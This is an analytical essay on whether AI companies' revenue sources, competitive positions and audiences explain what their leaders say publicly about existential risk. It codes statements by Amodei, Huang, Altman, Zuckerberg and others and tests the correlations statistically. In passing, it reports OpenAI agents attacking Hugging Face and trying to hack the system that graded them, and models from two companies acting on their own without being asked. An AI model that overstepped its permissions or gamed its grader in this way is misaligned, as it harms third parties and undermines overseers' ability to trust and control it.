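# Do business models predict what AI company leaders say publicly about risk?

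## The question, the companies and what would count as an answer

Since the mid-2010s, leaders of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have made public claims about the harm it may do. Some say it could cause human extinction, while others who work with much the same technology call such talk baseless. Journalists, lawmakers and rival executives often attribute these claims to commercial interests. They say that companies that warn of danger want publicity or helpful regulation, and that companies that offer reassurance have products to sell. This explanation can be partly tested by checking whether a company's business model (what it sells, to whom, and where its revenue and capital come from), its position among its rivals and the laws it faces predict what its leaders say.

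The disagreement was unusually open in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade (VandeHei and Allen, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies the chips for much of this work, told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and said of those who warn about AI that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026).

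### Making statements comparable

A risk statement is a public claim by a company leader about harm AI may do, including a claim that the harm is unlikely. Such statements are hard to compare because people use the terms loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that people on both sides of the debate used "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose using "existential risk" only for extinction. Here, it means the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. This wider sense suits company leaders better because they often speak of losing control without saying whether anyone dies.

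Even numerical estimates of AI risk may not be comparable, because speakers may be estimating different outcomes. The usual measure is p(doom), a guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some speakers mean extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. He lists Elon Musk of xAI at around 20 percent, Amodei at 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome, and Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, at 10 to 20 percent. Two weeks later, in *Enough predictions*, Scribner (2026) described Hinton's estimate as the chance that AI causes societal collapse.

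The standard remedy is coding, in which a reader sorts every statement under the same fixed headings and compares the statements under each one. Six headings cover most of what matters here. The table applies them to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that started the September exchange, and to Huang's reply on CBS.

| Heading | What the coder records | Amodei, September 2026 | Huang on CBS, September 2026 |
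|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Misuse, loss of control, economic disruption or other | Loss of control: a swarm of AI agents takes over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) | The end of the world |
| Severity | Local, large but recoverable, catastrophic, or existential | Large at first (hundreds of billions of dollars), then growing | Existential |
| Probability | A number or a phrase, with its date | No number; a worry about the next 6 to 12 months | 0 percent, for 2030 |
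| Product blamed | The speaker's own, a rival's, or everyone's | OpenAI's, then the whole industry's, Anthropic's included | None; he questions the motives of those who warn |
| Remedy | What the speaker wants done, and by whom | Outside evaluators inside each company, shared limits on pace, international coordination | Engineering work on safety, under existing law |
| Audience | Who hears or reads it | Readers of his website, with rivals and governments in view | Television viewers |

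Some of these entries took judgment. Amodei built his case on an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He then said that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, "including at Anthropic". A fair entry includes both points in that order, because the first alone would be recorded as criticism of a competitor. Severity is harder to judge. His scenario begins with damage a rich economy could absorb and then gets worse, with no stated end point. The comparison is between statements, and one person can make several that differ, so it would be wrong to enter "existential" on the basis of his talk of catastrophe elsewhere or to borrow his figure of 10 to 25 percent to fill the empty probability line.

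The two statements are compatible. A ruinous botnet in 2027 could still leave a world that exists in 2030, and Huang told CBS that concerns about safety were legitimate. Amodei and Huang disagree more clearly about the remedy. Amodei wants limits that governments would help to enforce, while Huang wants companies to answer to existing law before anyone writes new rules. Scribner reports that when the podcast host Ezra Klein put Hinton's estimate to Huang, Huang said the figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton himself calls such figures a "wild guess", so he and Huang seem to agree that the numbers are weak but disagree about whether to voice them.

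In any larger study, two people should code each statement separately, with the speaker's name and company removed where possible, because a coder who expects Nvidia to play down danger will tend to find that it does. The sample should include dull statements as well as famous ones, since newspapers pick out the extremes.

### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some developers release a model's trained parameters, called open weights, so that anyone can run or change the model. Others keep their models closed and sell access. The table shows the position of eight large American companies, one Chinese developer and one European one in late 2026.

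| Company | Main revenue | Models | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions; model access for businesses | Mostly closed | Private, with a reported filing to list |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude, largely for businesses | Closed | Listed since November 2026 |
| Google (Alphabet) | Advertising, then cloud computing | Closed Gemini; smaller open-weight Gemma | Listed |
| Microsoft | Business software and cloud computing | Mostly closed; some small open-weight models | Listed |
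| Meta | Advertising | Mixed; open weights for its Llama models | Listed |
| Amazon | Online retail and cloud computing | Mostly closed | Listed |
| Nvidia | Chips for AI data centers | Open-weight models as a sideline | Listed |
| SpaceX with xAI | Satellite internet and rocket launches | Mostly closed; open weights for some older Grok models | Listed since June 2026 |
| Alibaba (China) | Online retail and cloud computing | Mixed; many open-weight Qwen models | Listed |
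| Mistral (France) | Model access and custom systems for businesses and governments | Mixed | Private |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral make most of their money from selling AI models. For the others, AI supports an older business or, in Nvidia's case, creates demand for its chips. The entries also go out of date fast. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). In November it raised a record $81.3 billion by going public, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The evidence on OpenAI's plans is thinner and comes from a headline, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'* (Direct Message News, 2026). Companies can change this quickly, so a statement has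 to be matched to the company's business on the day its leader spoke.

### Four explanations

The most familiar explanation is that leaders say what benefits their companies financially. According to VandeHei and Allen, critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would favor them as incumbents. The second accusation is of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation for its own benefit. Huang says the companies asking for new laws really want relief from the laws they already face. He has a financial interest too, since a slower industry would probably buy fewer chips.

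If a company's interests shape what its leader says about risk, the leader's message should change when those interests change, for instance with a new source of revenue, a stock-market listing or a bill in Congress, even when nobody has learned anything new about AI. The remedies a leader asks for should also cost rivals more than they cost the leader's own company. But it can be hard to tell which statements serve a company's interests. Talk of danger might impress investors with the power of a product or frighten them off. When several leaders endorsed slowing development of their most lucrative models, one question in The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) was how investors eager for profits would react. An analyst who decides afterwards what was in the company's interest can explain any statement, so the analyst has to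 write down what would benefit the company before looking at what the leader said.

Beliefs may instead come before the business, through selection, if people with certain beliefs found or join certain companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) separates three corporate incentives for safety research (reputation, regulation, and making products more useful) from the values of the people in charge. It notes that the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI all counted reducing large-scale AI risks among their important motives, but leaves values out of its analysis, partly because companies may become more profit-driven as more money is involved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his own work on AI risk to 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and says that many recruits chose the company for some responsible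 practice it was known for. He is an interested party describing himself, but the 2016 research paper he points to is on record, and Delaney and colleagues drew on it for their own categories.

Selection can explain the pattern only if leaders' beliefs can shape company policy, and founder control is one way they can. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, gives Amodei and his six co-founders a joint 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. If selection explains the pattern, leaders' statements should predate the revenue that supposedly motivates them, survive a change of employer and hold even when they hurt the company's business. Selection also predicts that people who disagree will leave or never apply, and that beliefs will fit the company most closely where founders still hold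 power.

Leaders' statements may also reflect what they know, since those who build the strongest models may know more about the risks. VandeHei and Allen, who had spent months talking with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, thought it reckless to dismiss people who work with models the public has not seen. They also quote Samuel Marks, a research lead at Anthropic, who said that more senior employees are more concerned. If this explanation is right, alarm should be higher at the companies with the strongest models, and higher among the staff who test them than among those who sell them. It should rise after an internal discovery, and outsiders should also become more alarmed once the discovery is public.

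Amodei's September essay is what we would expect if private evidence shaped his position, since he says that AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face incident changed his mind. But the incident was public by then, so Huang could read about it too, and private evidence can account for only part of the difference between their positions. Marks's observation is also ambiguous. Senior employees usually hold more shares and joined earlier, so we would expect something similar from financial interest and selection.

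The last explanation is that leaders fit what they say to their audience. Coxon wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company's prospectus, which came about six weeks after Amodei's essay, mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. If this explanation is right, the same leader should sound different to different audiences in the same month, and leaders of different companies should sound alike to the same audience. Coxon's remark also suggests that executives sound calmer in public than they feel, which is the opposite of what critics who suspect hype would expect.

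### What a correlation can settle

Two things correlate when they tend to go together across cases. One may cause the other, or a third thing may cause both, which is called confounding. Swoboda and colleagues give an example from this debate. Talk of existential risk and investment in AI rose together, with funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, growing nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. Critics argue that the talk feeds the investment. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment boom, and the rapid development that followed gave people more to worry about.

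Comparing companies raises the same problem. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 developers of closed models broadly favored outside governance, while supporters of open weights were much less keen. Even if this pattern holds across many statements, it is compatible with all four explanations. Interest would explain it because strict rules might burden open-weight competitors most. Selection would too, because someone who fears AI is unlikely to found a company that permanently gives its models away. The pattern also fits knowledge, since closed developers tend to have the strongest models, and audience, since many of their customers are large organizations that like to hear a supplier talk about safety.

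There are also few cases. The ten companies have ten chief executives, while just five yes-or-no features of a company can combine in 32 ways. With ten cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5 percent level. The cases also influence one another, so there are effectively fewer than ten. The Business Times reported that, within about a day, Sam Altman of OpenAI adopted one of Amodei's proposals, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. All three were reacting to the same essay. If their companies and Anthropic count as one case, seven cases remain and the threshold rises to about 0.75. Some of the companies have older ties as well. Musk co-founded OpenAI, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Google and Amazon both hold stakes in Anthropic.

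A reliable correlation between business models and public statements is enough to predict what the next chief executive will say about risk. The cause matters when deciding whether to believe that person, because a warning based on evidence deserves more weight than one based on a sales plan. Comparisons within one person's career, or within one company across different audiences, are better suited to finding the cause because they keep more of the other factors constant.

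They don't hold all of it constant. Hong notes that Altman, who joined the calls for caution in 2026, had earlier argued that regulation would hinder AI companies. By the time he joined, OpenAI's agents had caused the Hugging Face incident, models were improving faster than before, and the company was reportedly preparing to sell shares. His financial interest, what he had learned, or both could have changed his position. A leader who changed position after a listing with no new incident, or after an incident with no listing expected, would be much better evidence.

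## How a company earns its money and what its leaders say

In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published late in 2024, the journalist Lovely collected public remarks about human extinction from AI by the leaders of the largest technology companies. Most dismissed the danger or avoided the subject, and only Elon Musk had said explicitly that AI could cause extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) had all said that it could. Lovely was testing the idea that large technology companies promote fear of extinction because it is good for business. If they did, he reasoned, the heads of the richest companies should promote it the most.

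Lovely's findings suggest a simple rule, that people warn about AI models if they sell them but not if they sell something else. The leaders' statements are so famous that nobody can write down a company's interests without already knowing what its leader said. It therefore helps to list both what each kind of company could gain from a warning and what it could lose.

### Selling models

Warning about AI risk might help OpenAI or Anthropic by making their products seem powerful, which appeals to investors and ambitious engineers. It might also attract customers who want a careful supplier. But these companies sell almost nothing except models, so they would suffer most if customers were scared off or a government restricted the technology. Commercial interest therefore doesn't clearly predict what these two companies will say about risk, even though people use it to explain their warnings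 more often than other companies'.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has said very different things about AI risk while selling much the same product. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". By that November he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct, according to a list of quotations Lovely published with his article. In a September 2024 essay, the only risk he named was disruption to jobs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and records what company leaders say, found him calmer still in 2025, when he wrote that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". In September 2026 he agreed with Amodei on the "need to pace the frontier", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026).

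Amodei's statements followed a similar path. In October 2023, he put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) in November 2024, he said he had never liked the term and that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". In a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) described the dangers at length but warned against "doomerism" and called the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling. Eight months later, he called for a slowdown and committed Anthropic to the first of three steps whether or not others followed (Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*).

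Both companies sold models throughout these years, so the kind of revenue they earn cannot explain why their leaders grew calmer and then more alarmed. It could still explain a lasting difference between these two men and the heads of other companies.

### Selling chips

Nvidia earns money when anyone builds or expands a large AI system, whoever owns the model. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, gains little if one developer's model seems more frightening than another's, and he would probably lose sales if the industry slowed down. But Hong (2026) points out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* that defending against rogue AI agents also takes computing power. A danger that customers can pay to reduce may therefore increase chip sales.

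Huang's statements fit these interests closely. In a November 2023 New Yorker profile, he compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. In July 2026 he called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense", and in September he told a G20 audience that governments should regulate actual harm and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone. Later that month he called doom predictions "hurtful" (Scribner) and a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

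On September 28 Nvidia released software that confines and monitors AI agents. An Nvidia vice president said it could have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, and Huang said that society would get the benefits of AI only "if we solve AI safety". He accepts dangers that engineering can fix, including some that Nvidia's products address, and rejects those that would require building less. But a person who sincerely believed that AI is a controllable machine would say the same things, and Huang has been more consistent over the years than Altman or Amodei.

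Huang is also only one example. The obvious second is C. C. Wei, who runs TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all advanced AI chips, but Lovely could find no public statement from him on the subject. Wei would lose from a slowdown much as Huang would, so financial interest may explain why neither man warns about AI risk, but it does not explain why only Huang argues the point in public.

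### Selling advertising

Meta and Google use AI to choose which advertisements to show people, and they need users and lawmakers to be comfortable with AI. They have less need to convince anyone that a model is powerful enough to be dangerous. Meta had another reason to be reassuring while it gave away its best models, because it could not recall the weights after releasing them.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has been dismissive of existential risk from AI for a decade, though his reasons have changed. In 2016 he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and likened it to worrying about plane crashes before anyone had built a plane. In April 2024 he claimed more narrowly that nothing the field would work on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. He also said it made sense to focus on biological weapons and, as the Future of Life Institute records, that he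 worried about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI.

By July 2026 Zuckerberg was arguing that it is "literally impossible" for a single superintelligence to be aligned with everyone at once (Knapp (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*). This is also a statement about risk, and the remedy it suggests, many AI systems controlled by many people, suits a company with Meta's history of open weights. When other leaders called for a slowdown that September, Zuckerberg said that safety was up to each company (ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026)). He argued that developers have a "strong natural incentive" to make agents behave because people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask (Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*).

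Lovely's compilation includes a passage from *Genius Makers*, by the journalist Cade Metz, that offers some evidence about Zuckerberg's motives. It describes a dinner in 2014 to which Zuckerberg invited Musk, hoping to talk him out of his public warnings. Zuckerberg had a commercial motive, since according to Metz he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. But the Facebook researchers he brought along also made a technical argument, reasonable in 2014, that DeepMind's systems could win simple video games and were useless for anything else. The commercial motive and the honest disagreement led to the same conclusion, as they often do in this debate.

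Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, is harder to classify. In April 2023 he told CBS that the downside of AI was that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The program's narrator then said this meant control over disinformation and fake images. Lovely could not tell whether the narrator was paraphrasing Pichai or guessing. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Pichai said the biggest risk could be "missing out".

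### Selling cloud computing and office software

Microsoft and Amazon sell computing and software to organizations that want reliable suppliers. Both also make money by hosting other companies' models for customers. A warning about human extinction would do little to help either company and might make cautious customers delay buying.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks). Lovely reads this as dismissing the danger, but his own compilation includes a less dismissive answer that Nadella gave on CBS four months earlier. Asked about AI ending humanity, Nadella said that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and that the answer was to start with uses in which humans are unquestionably in charge. Microsoft was then starting to sell an office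 assistant, which also fits that description.

Amazon's Andy Jassy wrote to shareholders in April 2024 that the benefits of AI would "astound us all", and did not mention extinction. Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Nadella's and Jassy's remarks are much older than the 2026 statements by Huang and Zuckerberg. They predate the attack on Hugging Face, so they are weak evidence of what Nadella or Jassy would say now.

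A more basic problem with the idea that business customers discourage warnings is that Anthropic also sells largely to businesses, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns more than almost anyone. If talk of catastrophe drove away corporate buyers, we would expect him to warn less.

### Who signed the 2023 statement

Interviews are hard to compare because leaders answer different questions. In contrast, everyone who signed the *Statement on AI Risk* endorsed the same sentence, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the statement in May 2023. The table draws on the statement and on the Future of Life Institute's record.

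| Company | Senior people who signed | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman; Mira Murati, chief technology officer; Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist; two other co-founders | Signed |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei, president; two other co-founders | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis; Shane Legg, chief AGI scientist; Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer | Signed |
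| Google | James Manyika, senior vice president; Marian Rogers Croak, vice president | Pichai not listed |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott, chief technology officer; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer | Nadella not listed |
| xAI | Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, co-founders | Musk not listed |
| Meta | No leaders | Zuckerberg did not sign |
| Nvidia and Amazon | None among the prominent names | Huang and Jassy not listed |

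The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) drew attention to Meta's absence among the signatories, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) noted both Meta's absence and Musk's. Musk had been warning about AI for nine years by then, so a missing signature is poor evidence of what someone thinks.

The rows for Google and Microsoft are the most informative. Both companies earn their money from something other than selling models, and at both, senior technical people signed but the chief executive did not. If a company's revenue determined what its leaders say, the technical people would not have signed either. Perhaps revenue matters most for the chief executive, who answers to shareholders and large customers. Scientists may also take the danger more seriously because they know more about the technology, or because people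 who already worried about it chose to work on it.

### A test with ten leaders

To see how much this evidence can support, we can count the leaders who have warned of extinction, meaning those who have ever publicly treated it as a real possibility. Four of ten leaders have done so, counting the nine chief executives in the table and Tim Cook, who ran Apple when Lovely compiled his list. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement, and Musk told senators in September 2023 that there was some chance, "above zero", that AI would kill everyone.

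Suppose that Altman and Amodei are the only two of the ten leaders whose companies depend on selling models for their income. If what leaders say had nothing to do with revenue, the probability that both would be among the four who warn would be 6/45, or about 0.13, since six of the 45 possible pairs of leaders consist of two who warn. That probability is too high to rule out coincidence.

Hassabis could also be counted as a model seller, since his laboratory builds Google's Gemini models. That would make three model sellers. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten, and only four of them consist entirely of people who warn. The probability falls to 4/120, or 0.03, which is below the usual 5 percent threshold. Reclassifying one person therefore makes the result significant, with no change in what any of the leaders said.

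Other choices move it further in both directions.

| How the cases are classified | Leaders | Who warn | Model sellers (all warn) | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Amodei sell models | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6/45 = 0.13 |
| Hassabis does too | 10 | 4 | 3 | 4/120 = 0.03 |
| Hassabis and Musk do too | 10 | 4 | 4 | 1/210 = 0.005 |
| Altman and Amodei only; Pichai also warns | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10/45 = 0.22 |
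| Altman and Amodei only; Pichai and Nadella also warn | 10 | 6 | 2 | 15/45 = 0.33 |
| Altman and Amodei only; Google counts once, through Pichai | 9 | 3 | 2 | 3/36 = 0.08 |

A careful coder could defend any of these rows. Pichai's remark on CBS about losing control arguably counts as a warning of existential risk. Nadella's use of the phrase "real problem" might too, although he was answering a question that assumed the danger.

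The result depends just as much on which ten people are chosen. If Cook were replaced by the chief executive of Mistral, another model seller, and that person had never warned of extinction, two of the three model sellers would have warned. The probability of at least two doing so by chance alone would be 0.33. Including a Chinese leader could shift the result the other way. The head of Z.ai, a developer in Beijing, signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

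The dates of the statements matter too. If a study coded only what Altman and Amodei said in the last months of 2024, when one named job losses and the other declined to give a p(doom), it would count no model seller as warning of extinction.

Small differences in wording can also change how a statement is coded. Altman's best-known line from 2015, that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world", appears without the words "sort of" in Lovely's compilation but with them in the Future of Life Institute's version. The Institute dates a warning by Hassabis to 2024, but the Guardian article it links to is from October 2023. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is an estimate of catastrophe, and it covers misuse and conflict between nations as well as loss of control, so he counts among those who warn of extinction only because of his signature.

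So the test cannot show that selling models makes a leader more likely to warn. The evidence about leaders who haven't warned is a little stronger. Huang, Zuckerberg, Jassy and Cook run companies that earn money in quite different ways, and none of them has clearly warned of extinction. Both model sellers have, and so have Hassabis and Musk.

### Google's two voices, and Musk

Pichai and Hassabis share a parent company, with the same shareholders and advertising revenue. Yet the Future of Life Institute found that leaders of Google DeepMind regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews and that Google's leaders do not. Something other than the parent's revenue has to explain the difference.

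DeepMind's history suggests that leaders' views on risk can influence which company they join. According to Metz, its founders refused to sell the laboratory to any buyer that would not guarantee an independent ethics board to oversee its most advanced AI. Zuckerberg balked at the condition, and Google bought the company in 2014. The founders' concern came before any revenue from Google and helped decide which advertising company they joined. Pichai and Hassabis also have different jobs. Pichai has to defend a business with billions of users, while Hassabis runs a research laboratory whose staff and rivals expect him to talk about where the technology is going.

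Musk is also a difficult case, because he kept warning about AI after he started selling it. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, when he ran a car company and a rocket company, nine years before he founded xAI. The warning was unlikely to help sell cars, and Tesla was developing driver-assistance software that relied on AI. In 2024, after founding xAI, he estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad". However, Metz writes that at a dinner in 2014, nobody could quite tell whether Musk believed what he was saying or was posturing.

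These two cases also show a problem with the test's probability of 0.03, which depends on classifying Hassabis and Musk by different standards. If we go by the part of the business each man runs, both Hassabis and Musk, who runs xAI, are model sellers, and the probability is 0.005. If we go by the parent company's main source of revenue, neither is, and the probability is 0.13. There is a case for treating them differently, since Musk runs the whole company and Hassabis runs only the laboratory, but we need to make it before calculating the probability.

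### Is danger an advertisement?

Many critics think companies that sell AI models warn about risk because the warnings advertise their products, since a product that could end the world must be very capable. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list several ways talk of existential risk can help a technology company in *Views on AI aren't binary*. It can make the technology sound sophisticated, make jobs at the company sound important, and encourage investment by supporting the view that AI will be extremely powerful. It may also shape regulation in the company's favor. They note that some critics would like safety researchers to admit that such talk benefits companies whether or not the concern is valid.

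The usual reply to the claim that risk warnings are marketing is that alarm frightens customers and invites restrictions. Lovely adds that by 2024 companies no longer needed fear to attract investors and engineers, if they ever had, and that Altman and Amodei had both become more upbeat as their companies grew. If the warnings had worked as advertising, the two would presumably have kept using them. Lovely also quotes an unnamed employee of a leading AI company who had talked privately with "basically everyone relevant" and thought the concern was usually genuine. The point about timing is the better argument, because an anonymous insider has an obvious reason to call the concern genuine.

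Sales figures do not show whether warning about AI risk helps or hurts a company, because demand for AI was strong enough to enrich companies whatever their leaders said. Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold in the year to mid-2026 while Amodei was publishing long essays about catastrophe, so the warnings cannot have lost the company many customers. But Nvidia's market value also rose about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, under a chief executive who played down the danger by comparing AI to a kitchen appliance.

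Amodei built his September 2026 warning about AI around an attack by OpenAI's agents, whereas an advertisement should show off the advertiser's own product. Companies do also disclose incidents involving their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that their models had acted on their own in ways nobody had asked for (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Such a disclosure shows that a model is capable, but also that it does not reliably follow instructions, which is a serious defect in a product that businesses want to leave running unattended.

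Zuckerberg's argument against a slowdown counts against the theory that companies' warnings about AI are advertising. He says people avoid agents that do not do what they ask. If so, a company that admits its agents misbehave should lose customers. Huang opposes a slowdown for similar reasons, but he suspects the companies that give these warnings of hidden motives. The two views are compatible only if the warnings are aimed at investors or lawmakers, since they would put customers off.

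The theory that risk warnings serve as advertising probably works best for vague and distant dangers, such as "lights out for all of us," which suggest that the technology is powerful without pointing to a fault in any product on sale. It probably works much less well for a report that a company's own model broke into someone else's computers.

### Fourteen essays by executives

Most of the evidence so far consists of short quotations chosen because they were striking. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied longer texts more systematically. He looked for an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems, which he calls the techno-supremacy doctrine. He began with 19 powerful people in AI, including chief executives, technology chiefs and venture capitalists, and searched for their essays, opinion pieces and book chapters of at least 750 words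 published since 2017. He found 32 texts and kept two each by the seven people who had written most substantially on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman (who now runs Microsoft's AI division), and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

He then labelled individual sentences using a fixed scheme. Some labels mark faith in technology, such as a promise of a utopian future. Others mark how the author handles a concern, for instance by admitting a risk, dismissing it, or proposing a technical or non-technical remedy. He gave each label a weight of one or two and adjusted the counts for the length of the text. A text's score is its total for labels that favor technology minus its total for labels that count against it.

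In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then tried to manage, justify or resolve it in a way that favored technology. The exception, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, acknowledged no concerns. Pérez-Urbina considers the pattern insidious when the proposed answer is more technology, because repetition makes it seem natural for technology to fix the harm it causes. When Nvidia launched its safety software in September 2026, it also acknowledged a risk and then offered technology as the answer.

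However, we can learn little about the influence of revenue from this finding. Every author who admitted a risk went on to offer a resolution, whether he sold models, advertising or shares in a fund, so the habit cannot depend on what each of them sells.

The scores vary much more, and they do not follow the source of revenue either. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy had the most critical score, while Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, from 2024, was among the most favorable to technology, though both men were selling models. The three investors' scores also ranged widely, from Andreessen's manifesto to a chapter by Taneja that balanced the two sides almost exactly. Five of the seven authors were more favorable to technology in their later text than in their earlier one. Pichai was one of them, though Google relied on advertising in both 2020 and 2025.

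Pérez-Urbina treats the scores as rough guides and warns that two texts by one person may differ because of the occasion or audience. The study has a single author and reports no second coder, so nobody knows whether another reader would have labelled the sentences the same way.

The score also gives more weight to proposing a technical remedy, which counts two points for technology, than to admitting a risk, which counts one point against it. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and wants more research on controlling it would therefore score as an enthusiast on a passage that did each once and nothing else. Most people who write about a problem acknowledge it before proposing an answer, including people with nothing to sell.

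The sample lacks many of the leaders needed to compare companies by how they earn revenue. Hassabis and Musk had published nothing long enough to qualify, and Huang, Zuckerberg, Nadella and Jassy did not make the final selection, so the study includes no chip seller and nobody from Meta or Amazon. Suleyman is listed under Microsoft, but he published both of his texts while running Inflection AI, a start-up that built its own models, before he joined Microsoft in March 2024.

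## Competitive position and calls to slow down

Revenue could not explain why Altman and Amodei grew calmer and then more alarmed, but competitive position might. A company can go from trailing its rivals to leading them within months. A slowdown in AI development would help some companies and hurt others, and we can work out which before looking at what their leaders said.

### Who gains from a slowdown

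The answer depends on how the slowdown works. Suppose one developer would need six months at today's pace to build what the leading developer has now. The table shows where the two would stand after a year under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | After one year | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | The leader is still six months ahead | Neither |
| The leader alone drops to half speed | The follower has drawn level | The follower |
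| Nobody may go beyond the leader's present level | The follower drew level after six months | The follower |
| Everyone drops to half speed | The leader is ahead by the same amount of progress, which now takes the follower a year to make up | The leader |

A freeze gives followers time to catch up, while a shared speed limit can preserve the leader's advantage and let it sell the best model for longer. In practice, a speed limit might hurt followers less than this suggests, because they can copy methods that the leader spent heavily to develop.

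A chip seller loses sales under any slowdown. A developer that is losing money has a separate reason to favor a shared slowdown, because it could cut spending without falling behind competitors.

If commercial interests determine what company leaders say, we would expect companies that are behind to call for a freeze, companies that are ahead to call for a limit that binds everyone, chip sellers to oppose both, and no company to offer to slow down alone.

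### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the newest model from OpenAI, which led the field. Musk signed the letter, and critics later objected that he was setting up a competitor to OpenAI at the time.

The dates support them. Musk's new company, X.AI Corp., registered in Nevada on March 9, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4, and the letter is dated March 22. Musk therefore already had an AI company when he signed. Most readers of the letter could not have known this, because The Wall Street Journal revealed the company's existence only on April 14. Musk announced it in July, and it released its first model, Grok, in November. The freeze would not have set xAI back, since it had no model yet.

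Musk had been warning about AI since 2014 and might well have signed even without an AI company. The reactions of two other leaders are more useful evidence, and both fit what their business interests would suggest. Altman, whose company was in the lead, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, a smaller developer, signed it.

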